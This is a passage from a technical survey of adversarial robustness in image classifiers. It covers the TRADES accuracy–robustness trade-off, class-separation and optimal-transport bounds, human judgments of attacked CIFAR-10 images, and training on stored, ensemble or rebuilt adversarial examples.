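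However, Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no one can yet change the amount of superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changes too. A robust network might also be easier to describe only because it ignores fine detail. If Gorton and Lewis are right, robustness reduces accuracy because it uses up capacity. A network that can't pack its features together needs more units to store them all. The limit would then come from the size of the network rather than from the images, which would fit the gains from larger networks.

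### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to control the balance between the two accuracies. They began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary.

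For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error under 20-step PGD was 40.3%. For a TRADES network of the wide type, they were 15.1% and 28.3%. The TRADES network thus made slightly more mistakes on unaltered pictures and left far fewer of its correct answers open to attack. (As an earlier section explained, it also benefited from stopping near its peak.)

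Both kinds of error jump when an answer flips, so gradients can't reduce them directly. TRADES instead minimizes the sum of two smooth terms: the ordinary loss, which lowers the natural error, and β times a KL divergence, which lowers the boundary error. The KL term makes the network give similar probabilities for the unaltered and attacked pictures, whether or not those probabilities are correct. The attack maximizes this divergence rather than the loss on the true label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered picture, so PGD has to start from a slightly shifted point.

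The weight β sets how much a change in the network's output under attack counts compared with a wrong answer. Suppose a network with two classes gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.23. A network that assigns 50% to every picture has a higher ordinary loss, 0.69, but a divergence of zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total loss, 0.33, so training favors it. With β = 6, its total rises to 1.46, and training favors the network whose output is the same for every picture.

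Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD. (They wrote the weight as 1/λ.)

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

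Zhang and colleagues also gave an extreme example of this conflict, in which a line is divided into stripes as wide as the attacker's budget and labelled alternately +1 and −1. The classes lie so close together that an attacker can push almost any point into a neighbouring stripe, so a classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly has a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of only 50%.

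### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether real pictures from different classes lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. For every picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. If two pictures are more than twice the budget apart, an attacker can't turn them into the same picture.

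| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 54/255 in at least one pixel value, which is more than three times the 16/255 that equals twice the perturbation budget. The SVHN figures exclude three bad examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

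Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least twice the budget apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. That classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacked CIFAR-10 training image is at most 8 steps from its own class, since the original image belongs to it. It is at least 54 − 8 = 46 steps from every other class, so the classifier always labels it correctly.

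"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" attributes the conflict between standard and robust accuracy on data with separated classes to current training methods, not to the data. The paper also notes that its theorem about separated classes doesn't apply to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because the Gaussian classes in that model overlap.

### Why a classifier that exists may be hard to learn

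Building the perfect classifier requires knowing every picture that belongs to each class, but the training set has only 50,000 examples. A new picture of a cat may be 100 steps from the nearest cat in that set and 60 from the nearest dog. Labeling it by the nearest training picture would then give the wrong answer, even though the attack can't change the picture enough to turn it into a picture of a dog.

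The ℓ∞ distance is also a poor measure of how much the content of two pictures differs. It is only the largest difference among 3,072 values, and almost any two different photographs differ by a lot somewhere. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels at random would still leave the classes well separated, apart from any near-duplicates. A robust classifier for the sample would still exist, but it would be useless on new pictures. Networks can find such classifiers in practice. As an earlier section described, TRADES training fitted random labels on attacked pictures.

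Data can pass the separation test even when accuracy and robustness provably conflict. With the numbers above for the model of Tsipras and colleagues, any two of 50,000 sampled examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while twice the attacker's budget is 0.12. But no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy on new examples from that model. A gap between classes in a sample therefore doesn't rule out overlap in the distribution it came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution, but they argue that close pictures from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

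The table shows where adversarial training falls short in experiments on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. The robust gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

| Training | Clean, training | Clean, test | Robust, test | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| PGD | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 42.65 |
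| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | – | 84.69% | 52.32% | 26.49 |

The PGD-trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images, close to that of the classifier the theorem guarantees for that sample. Its robust accuracy was lower on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap and improved the robust test accuracy of TRADES, but left that of PGD training almost unchanged.

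### Raising both accuracies at once

The best networks have so far improved in both clean and robust accuracy. If the images made a conflict between the two unavoidable, gains in one should eventually lower the other. Between the 2018 and 2024 entries in the RobustBench table, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. Wu, Song and colleagues' larger transformer did better still on both. Its clean accuracy exceeds that of the ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard, though that network was not trained on generated images.

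Extra images account for much of this. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses them with the aim of protecting clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained classifier first produces outputs for unlabelled images, and the robust network then learns to match those outputs both with and without an attack. When Yang and colleagues tried a version of this method without extra images, it did no better overall than PGD training, with 83.87% clean and 41.75% robust accuracy at one setting.

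Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than non-robust ones, as Bunzel's 2026 survey shows. For a given network and dataset, settings such as β still trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but with more data and better designs, the same gain in robust accuracy now lowers clean accuracy less.

### Ceilings from overlapping pictures

A mathematical ceiling is a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier, whatever its design or training. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of pictures that an attacker can make identical. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most twice the perturbation budget apart, the attacker can change both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it must get the cat or the horse wrong.

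Counting such pairs gives a minimum error. Take four cats and four horses, and suppose one cat can become identical to one horse. Any classifier then gets at least one of the eight wrong, an error of 12.5%. If the same cat can also become identical to a second horse, the minimum stays the same, because a classifier can give up the cat and keep both horses. The method therefore looks for the largest set of pairs that share no picture. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, extends this to whole distributions:

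lowest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2

C is the share of one class left unpaired when as many of its members as possible are matched one-to-one with indistinguishable members of the other class. In the example, C is 3/4.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two CIFAR-10 classes, with 2,000 training images per class. With ℓ2 budgets, the gap between the minimum error and the error of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 widened as the budget grew. Beyond a budget of about 1.5, three times the usual one, training no longer converged. They think this is because such a large attack brings much of the data close to the boundary between the classes. In the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were not very informative.

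Yang and colleagues' distances give the same result for all ten classes. No two CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are within 16 steps of each other, so there are no pairs to count and the ceiling is 100%. That ceiling is consistent with the measured 73.71% but can't explain it. The calculation also has the same weakness as the separation test, because the sample may be missing pictures that overlap in the distribution.

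### Ceilings from Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach if it knew the data distribution exactly. Without an attack, it comes from inputs that could belong to more than one class. It must be small on CIFAR-10, because the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on the test set. An attack can raise it by erasing the evidence that separates the classes.

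For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, a standard deviation of 1 in every feature and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, Bhagoji and colleagues' result gives an exact ceiling:

highest robust accuracy = Φ(√(sum over features of max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)²))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. The attacker can remove up to ε from each feature's mean, so any feature with a mean smaller than ε contributes nothing.

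Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a hundred others have a mean of 0.3. With no attack, the best classifier uses all of them and is 99.98% accurate. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can reduce the large feature's mean to 1.7 and the others to 0, so robust accuracy can't exceed Φ(1.7), or 95.5%. A classifier that uses only the large feature reaches this limit, but its clean accuracy is 97.7%. The classifier with the best clean accuracy falls to 83% under the same attack. In this example, the reduction in the feature means both limits robust accuracy and makes it conflict with clean accuracy.

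*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to bound the Bayes error under attack, and gives explicit bounds that depend on the geometry of each class in high dimensions. Computing any of these bounds for CIFAR-10 requires knowing or estimating the distribution of photographs, and the result is only as accurate as the estimate. The measured record of 73.71% for this budget provides a check. If the computed ceiling were well below that, either the estimate would be wrong or AutoAttack would be missing many adversarial examples.

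### What people see in the attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, which can interpret images, did the same. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

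The human judges' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 identified 44.12% of the attacked pictures correctly. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not.

In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object. Researchers chose the budget of 8/255 assuming that the true label would still fit the altered image, and these pictures suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

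To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. Adding the average number of remaining pictures that the three people identified gives 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%. The human figure is close to the plateau of about 90% that their scaling law predicts for perfect generated pictures, which they took as support for a real limit.

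The estimate is rough. Nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures, and if people misread 2% of them, the figure would fall to 89%. Three judges are too few to show how much people vary. These three also knew that a network had misclassified every picture they judged, which could have made them more careful or too suspicious of the obvious answer.

People would also make some of these errors without the attack. An average accuracy of 90.46% overall means people identified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions must then have been between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% drop is relative or in percentage points. So 3 to 4 of the 9.5 percentage points that people missed come from pictures that are hard to recognize even without an attack.

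Another difficulty is that AutoAttack computed the changes to fool the network rather than people. A picture counts against the network if any permitted change fools it, but people saw only one change per picture. An attack aimed at human vision might find changes that fool people in many of the other 7,371 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues state that their figures measure only how often the correct class remains visible, not how people would do under an attack designed to fool them.

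A classifier might also do better than people. Every value in an attacked picture is still within 8 steps of the original, and the picture may contain traces of the correct class that people don't notice. The 90% figure is therefore not a measurement of human robustness or a proven upper limit for networks.

Even if one accepts the judges' decisions, invalid pictures account for only 727, or 28%, of the record network's errors. The other 1,902 remained recognizable by the study's rule. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But all the invalid pictures come from the network's mistakes, so removing them can only raise its score. An attack on a different network would produce different invalid pictures, so a fair comparison would need new human judgments for each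 network.

Invalid pictures could also matter during training, since Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training attacks can produce them. The network then learns, for example, to label as "horse" a picture that people would call a deer. Some researchers blame this kind of label error for robust overfitting.

### Whether robust classifiers categorize as people do

If robust networks used the same boundaries between categories as people, their remaining errors should fall mostly on pictures that people also find ambiguous. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator. They searched the generator's inputs for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently put in different ImageNet classes. Ten people then chose between those two classes for each picture.

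As the opening section reported, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The design largely forces this result, because people must side with one of the two classifiers, which makes the pair's average agreement exactly 50%. The design doesn't fix each classifier's own score, but all four scored between 48.6% and 51.3%, so none was clearly closer to people than the others.

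Seventeen other robust classifiers allow a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusual, since the search chose ones that robust networks disagreed on, and the generator made them from scratch instead of altering real pictures within a perturbation budget. But people largely agreed on what they showed, so ambiguity alone can't explain the classifiers' errors.

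## Training on adversarial examples made in advance against other models

People can still recognize most of the attacked pictures that the record network gets wrong, so a better classifier should be possible. PGD training uses only adversarial examples computed against the network's current weights. External adversarial examples come from other sources, such as attacks on another network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers can compute these examples once, store them and mix them into the training set. This would be worthwhile if it made the network more robust than PGD training alone does.

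### The most an external example can reveal

Let x′ be any altered version of a training picture x that stays within the budget. For every setting of the weights θ,

L(θ, x′, y) ≤ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The right-hand side is the inner maximum, taken over all permitted versions of the input, including x′. The inequality therefore holds however x′ was produced. It also holds on average over the training set, so the average loss on external examples cannot exceed the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimize.

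PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and an example made against another model can raise the loss further only where PGD has missed that maximum. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Pan and Yao, AutoAttack reduced accuracy about 5 to 6 points more than a short PGD attack did. So for roughly one test picture in 20, a short PGD attack misses a change that causes a misclassification. AutoAttack may miss some too, so the true share may be higher.

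Attacks on such networks succeed mostly on pictures outside the training set. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on fewer than half of the test pictures. Even finding every failure on the training pictures would not by itself close that gap.

Examples made against other models can add much more to single-step training than to PGD training. On the adversarially trained Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues examined, examples from undefended networks caused more errors than the network's own. In contrast, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an error rate of 50.0% on its own seven-step examples, 35.8% on examples from a separately trained robust copy, and 14.0% on examples from an ordinarily trained copy.

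### What an external example can still change

Adding an external example changes the training objective, so it can affect where training ends even if its loss is lower than the PGD example's. Suppose one setting of the weights has a worst-case loss of 0.60 and a loss of 0.40 on the external examples, while another has 0.62 and 0.20. The first is better if training uses only the worst-case loss. If the two losses count equally, their averages are 0.50 and 0.41, so the second is better. The second setting does slightly worse on the attacked training pictures, but it might do better on new ones, just as a flat minimum can. The inequality doesn't show whether it will, because it compares losses only on training pictures and at one setting of the weights.

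An external example can also help when its loss equals that of the PGD example. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (1, 0), the altered inputs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.1) have the same loss, and a training step on either one alone lowers the worst-case margin. If PGD finds the first input and another source supplies the second, a small training step of size t can use the average of their gradients. This step changes the weights to (1 + 0.2t, 0.2t) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.02t.

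However, a second run of PGD from a different starting point could have produced the same example. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarting PGD within a training step, which suggests that the effect is small in practice.

The inequality does not cover two other cases. First, an external example might be an altered version of a picture that isn't in the training set. Its loss can then be higher than any PGD finds on the existing pictures, but the benefit comes mainly from the new picture, which PGD could attack directly, as it does with generated pictures. Second, the example might contain a change that the budget does not allow, such as a rotation or a few completely altered pixels. Training on it could make the network robust to that kind of change. Li and colleagues' MNIST network, which withstood ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks, had much room to improve in this way. But robust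 accuracy at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm would not measure the improvement.

### Why a fixed set falls short

A stored adversarial example is one that the network it was made against misclassifies, but training changes the network. The earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1) provides an example. With ε = 0.3, its input (0.5, 0.2) can be changed to (0.2, 0.5), which it gets wrong. Suppose we store this altered input and train on it together with the original. The table gives the margins of the old weights and of two possible new ones, where a positive margin means a correct answer.

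| Weights | Original input | Stored example | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0, 3) | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both new classifiers get the original input and the stored example right. The one with weights (0, 3) has the lower average logistic loss on the two, 0.32 compared with 0.54 for (1, 0). But an attacker who knows the new weights can lower the second coordinate of the original input from 0.2 to −0.1, and (0, 3) then fails by a wider margin than the original classifier did. Only (1, 0) withstands a fresh attack. Training on examples made against the current weights would have exposed the problem at once, because the attack changes direction as soon as the second weight changes sign.

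A large enough fixed set would avoid this. The worst change for a linear classifier always lies at a corner of the permitted region, so with two input values, storing four corners is enough. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so its permitted region has 2^3,072 corners (a 925-digit number), which is too many to store. PGD instead computes only the corner that is worst for the current weights.

### Stored examples in practice

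In the first experiment of this kind, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on the original digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. The pool was only partly fixed, because they kept replacing a random part of it with newly computed examples throughout training. They compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision technique that collects the training examples a model gets wrong and trains on them again.

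The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of this size using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. These errors were measured on unaltered digits, so they show better ordinary accuracy but don't measure robustness. The gain over weight decay was about 40 of the 10,000 test digits. The researchers saw this gain only when they made adversarial examples from each layer's outputs, kept a separate pool for each layer, and used each pool to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than altered pictures.

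In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) compared a fully fixed set of adversarial examples with current attacks. They used the Adult Income data, 45,222 census records from which a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, and ε is measured in standard deviations of each field. To make the fixed set, they attacked an ordinarily trained classifier with PGD and added ten altered copies to the clean data. They then trained a new classifier on the combined data and ran new attacks against it.

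The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses.

| Classifier and training | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.45% | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression, ten stored copies | 69.56% | 54.98% | 40.38% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression, current attacks | 74.02% | 73.28% | 72.54% | 71.88% |
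| Small network, ordinary | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
| Small network, ten stored copies | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
| Small network, current attacks | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

Under every attack, the classifiers trained on stored copies did much worse than those that had seen no adversarial examples. With logistic regression at ε = 0.2, training on stored copies gave 40.38%, ordinary training 68.82% and training on current attacks 72.54%. The small network trained on stored copies had the best accuracy on unaltered records but the worst under attack. At ε = 0.3 it ranked the records almost in reverse, giving a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner only 2.4% of the time.

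The figures for stored copies are averages, and Rivas and Frank did not keep the individual results. The other figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of less than half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The training attack was also weak, with ten steps that could move a field by at most 0.1. The classifiers still remained accurate at three times that distance because each new attack was computed against the current weights.

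Stored changes probably do so much damage because they reveal the label. An attack on logistic regression moves every high earner's record in one direction and every low earner's in the opposite direction, since the direction depends only on the label and the signs of the frozen weights. With ten altered copies for each original, about 91% of the training records contain such a shift. A new classifier can learn to recognize the class from the shift, and a fresh attack then only has to reverse that shift. Logistic regression's drop in clean accuracy from 76.45% to 69.56% fits this explanation, because unaltered records contain no shift.

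Image networks can learn from such changes too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, then relabelled the picture with that class. A picture of a cat, for example, looked unchanged to a person but was labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. Its accuracy was 43.7%, although a network that learned only from what a person could see in the training pictures would have put the test pictures in the wrong classes. When they chose each picture's new class at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

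The small changes therefore contain information about the classes that a second network can use. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, this information helped on real pictures because the labels matched the classes the changes pointed to. A stored training set for robustness keeps the correct labels, but its changes point away from them. If a picture of a cat was changed toward "deer", a network that learns the change would associate evidence for "deer" with the label "cat". Nobody has shown that this happened with Rivas and Frank's census data, but it would produce the reversed rankings they measured.

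### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues designed the best-known method that uses external examples, and they avoided some of these problems by mixing stored and current attacks. Their aim was to repair single-step training, in which a network can reach a low loss by distorting its own gradients. A network can't weaken an attack computed against another, frozen network. They called the method ensemble adversarial training. It works as follows:

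```
for each batch of 16 pictures:
    choose a source at random: the current network or one of the frozen networks
    for half of the pictures:
        replace x with a single-step adversarial example computed against the source
    update the current network on all 16 pictures
```

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" describes three ImageNet classifiers trained with a perturbation budget of 16/256. One Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples made from two frozen networks and from its own gradients, which supplied about a third of them. A second Inception v3 used three frozen networks, and an Inception ResNet v2, a larger design, used two. All the frozen networks had ordinary training.

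The examples from frozen networks never change, so a program can compute them once for the whole training set. With two frozen networks, only one batch in three then needs a new attack, so the average batch takes less computation than in single-step adversarial training. But Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge, compared with the 187 that Kurakin and colleagues reported for single-step adversarial training, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the examples were harder.

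To test the result, the researchers computed adversarial examples against three other networks that were not used in training. They used five attacks, including PGD, on each network and on all three together, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, with the highest error rate across the 20 attacks in the last column.

| Network and training | No attack | Single-step, white-box | Worst transfer attack |
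|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

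On Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error without an attack rose by only 0.4 points. The attacks used 10,000 images, so the 7.5-point drop is far larger than chance would produce. Adding a third frozen network lowered the worst transfer error of Inception v3 by only another 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that variety among the frozen networks added little.

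Gradient masking also decreased with ensemble training. On the single-step Inception v3, the single-step attack had reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found. After ensemble training, the share rose to 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. On Inception ResNet v2, it rose from 8% to 14%. An attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than an attack with a random step followed by a gradient step, as expected when gradients are informative.

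This recovery helps to explain the surprising 43.3% error rate in the table. Inception v3 trained with three frozen networks made far more errors on its own single-step examples than the single-step network did, although it resisted transfer attacks better. The researchers attributed the higher error rate to the smaller share of its own examples in training, about a quarter. Less masking also makes the white-box attack stronger, so the higher rate partly reflects a more accurate measurement.

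They then counted the separate directions in which an attacker could fool the network. For each of 500 pictures, they looked for up to 100 perpendicular changes that followed the gradient and caused an error. With the larger budgets, the single-step Inception v3 had none for about 80% of the pictures and more than 90 for most of the others. After ensemble training with two frozen networks, only a small fraction of pictures had many such directions. Because the search follows gradients, it can miss harmful directions when gradients are masked, so the 80% figure is probably misleading.

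### Robust to transfer, weak against white-box attacks

Ensemble training did not protect the networks against an attacker with access to their weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that white-box attacks that took several steps, or started with a random step, caused about as many errors as they had on the Inception v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, where they succeeded on well over half the images.

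"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" treats each source of adversarial examples as a separate distribution of training data and uses an existing result on learning from several distributions. The result limits the error under a new transfer attack, provided that the attack is not much stronger on average than those in training. A white-box attack computed against the finished network is much stronger, so the result doesn't apply to it.

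A 2017 competition at the NIPS conference, which tested defences on adversarial images that other teams had made without access to them, gave similar results. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with 95.3% accuracy against 89.9% for the runner-up. The organizers had chosen easy images, on which the network was 97.9% accurate without an attack. The researchers then published the network, so other teams could compute attacks against it directly, and most of the final entries built on it.

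A high average accuracy over transfer attacks can hide serious weaknesses. The final winner, a method for removing adversarial noise, also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to as little as 11.8%. An entry that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack.

If transfer attacks were the only threat, training on external examples might be preferable to PGD training. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues (2018), who attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with a network trained to generate adversarial changes. Classifiers with ensemble training often resisted these attacks better than classifiers trained on multi-step examples. This can happen because PGD training uses the network's capacity on worst cases that transfer attacks rarely produce.

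The ImageNet results are indirect evidence about PGD training. All the networks trained with external examples started from a method whose own attack reached 7% or 8% of the available loss, so almost any outside source could supply harder examples. A short PGD attack on a PGD-trained network comes much closer to the maximum, and external examples are mostly easier than the ones it produces.

### Robustness from the pictures alone

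Data made in advance can also carry over some of what a robust network has learned, without any attack during the new training. Ilyas and colleagues showed this with a "robust dataset", a version of CIFAR-10 rebuilt from the features of a PGD-trained network. For an input picture x, let g(x) be the list of values in the network's last layer before the class scores. The researchers replaced each training picture x with a new picture x_r that nearly minimizes

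‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

To find x_r, they started from another training picture, chosen at random, and changed its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's features matched those of x. They gave the new picture x's label. If x shows a frog and the starting picture shows a truck, the result contains the features the robust network uses to recognize a frog. Details that don't affect these features, such as a faint texture, still come from the truck. Because the starting pictures are random, those details are unrelated to the labels, and learning them does not help a new network classify pictures.

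The researchers then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test set. The budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm, so the figures are not comparable with the usual ℓ∞ results.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| PGD, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
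| Ordinary, robust dataset started from other pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, dataset rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the last row, a control, the researchers rebuilt the pictures the same way but matched the features of an ordinary network, and the new network had almost no robustness. The robustness in the two rows above therefore came from the robust network's features rather than the rebuilding. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the one that supplied the features, so the pictures were not just a coded copy of that network's weights.

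Masked gradients could have inflated these figures, so Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, searched over step sizes and tried a loss based on score differences. None of these attacks lowered accuracy by more than another two points. They could not use AutoAttack, which did not yet exist, but ordinary training does not run attacks against the network, so it does not favor weights that make those attacks fail.

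The new networks were still far less robust than the one that supplied the features. At a budget of 0.5, they had 21.85% or 29.40% accuracy, compared with 70.90% for the original network. The researchers traced the loss to two causes. The new networks were less robust on unseen rebuilt pictures than on those in their training set, and even less robust on real pictures, which look different from rebuilt ones.

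The method also doesn't save computation. It requires a network already trained with PGD, and its 1,000 gradient steps per picture are about as many as 143 epochs of seven-step PGD would use. It is useful as evidence of where robustness comes from. Kindermans and Staats trained an ordinary network on 66 million clean drawings and found almost no robustness to small pixel changes. Ilyas and colleagues used only as many pictures as CIFAR-10 has, but removed the fragile features from them. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a partly robust network.

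These rebuilt pictures lie far outside the perturbation budget around the pictures whose labels they share, so they are not adversarial examples, and the inequality at the start of this section does not limit their loss. They could in principle help PGD training, for example by making fragile features useless from the start. The experiment didn't test this, because it used the rebuilt pictures only with ordinary training.

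### Adding to a network that is already robust

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, used examples made in advance to add a second defence to classifiers already made robust by PGD training or TRADES on CIFAR-10. They kept each classifier fixed and placed in front of it a pre-processing network trained to remove adversarial changes from a picture before it reaches the classifier. Such networks are usually trained on examples computed against the classifier alone, which stay the same throughout training because the classifier never changes.

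Adding the pre-processing network often reduced robustness. When the attacker computed gradients through both networks, using PGD, AutoAttack or a third attack, the combination could be much less robust than the classifier alone. In one test, the attacker used the pre-processing network to amplify the changes to the pictures. Their average difference from the originals in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) rose from 7.51 before pre-processing to 18.68 after it.

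Zhou and colleagues then retrained two of the pre-processing methods on examples computed against the whole combination, which change as the pre-processing network learns. White-box robustness improved significantly, but not enough to remove the damage. This agrees with Rivas and Frank's finding on census data that, with the same kind of attack in training, examples computed against the current weights protect a system much better than examples that aren't.

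Tramèr and colleagues started from single-step training, Rivas and Frank replaced current attacks instead of adding to them, and Zhou and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, so none of their results shows whether adding external examples would help a PGD-trained network that continued to learn. A direct test would take such a network at its peak, before robust overfitting sets in, and continue training two copies for the same computing time. One copy would train only on current PGD examples, and the other would also train on external ones. AutoAttack would then measure the robust accuracy of both. A third copy, trained with an extra PGD run in each step, would show whether any gain required an outside source.

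Cascade adversarial training, which Wang and Yu (2019) mention in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, has a similar design. Na and colleagues (2018) combined examples from an already defended network with examples computed against the network in training. A defended network is a more promising source than an ordinary one, since examples from Mądry and colleagues' robust copy fooled their network far more often than those from the ordinary copy. But the robust copy's examples still fooled it less often than examples computed against the network itself.

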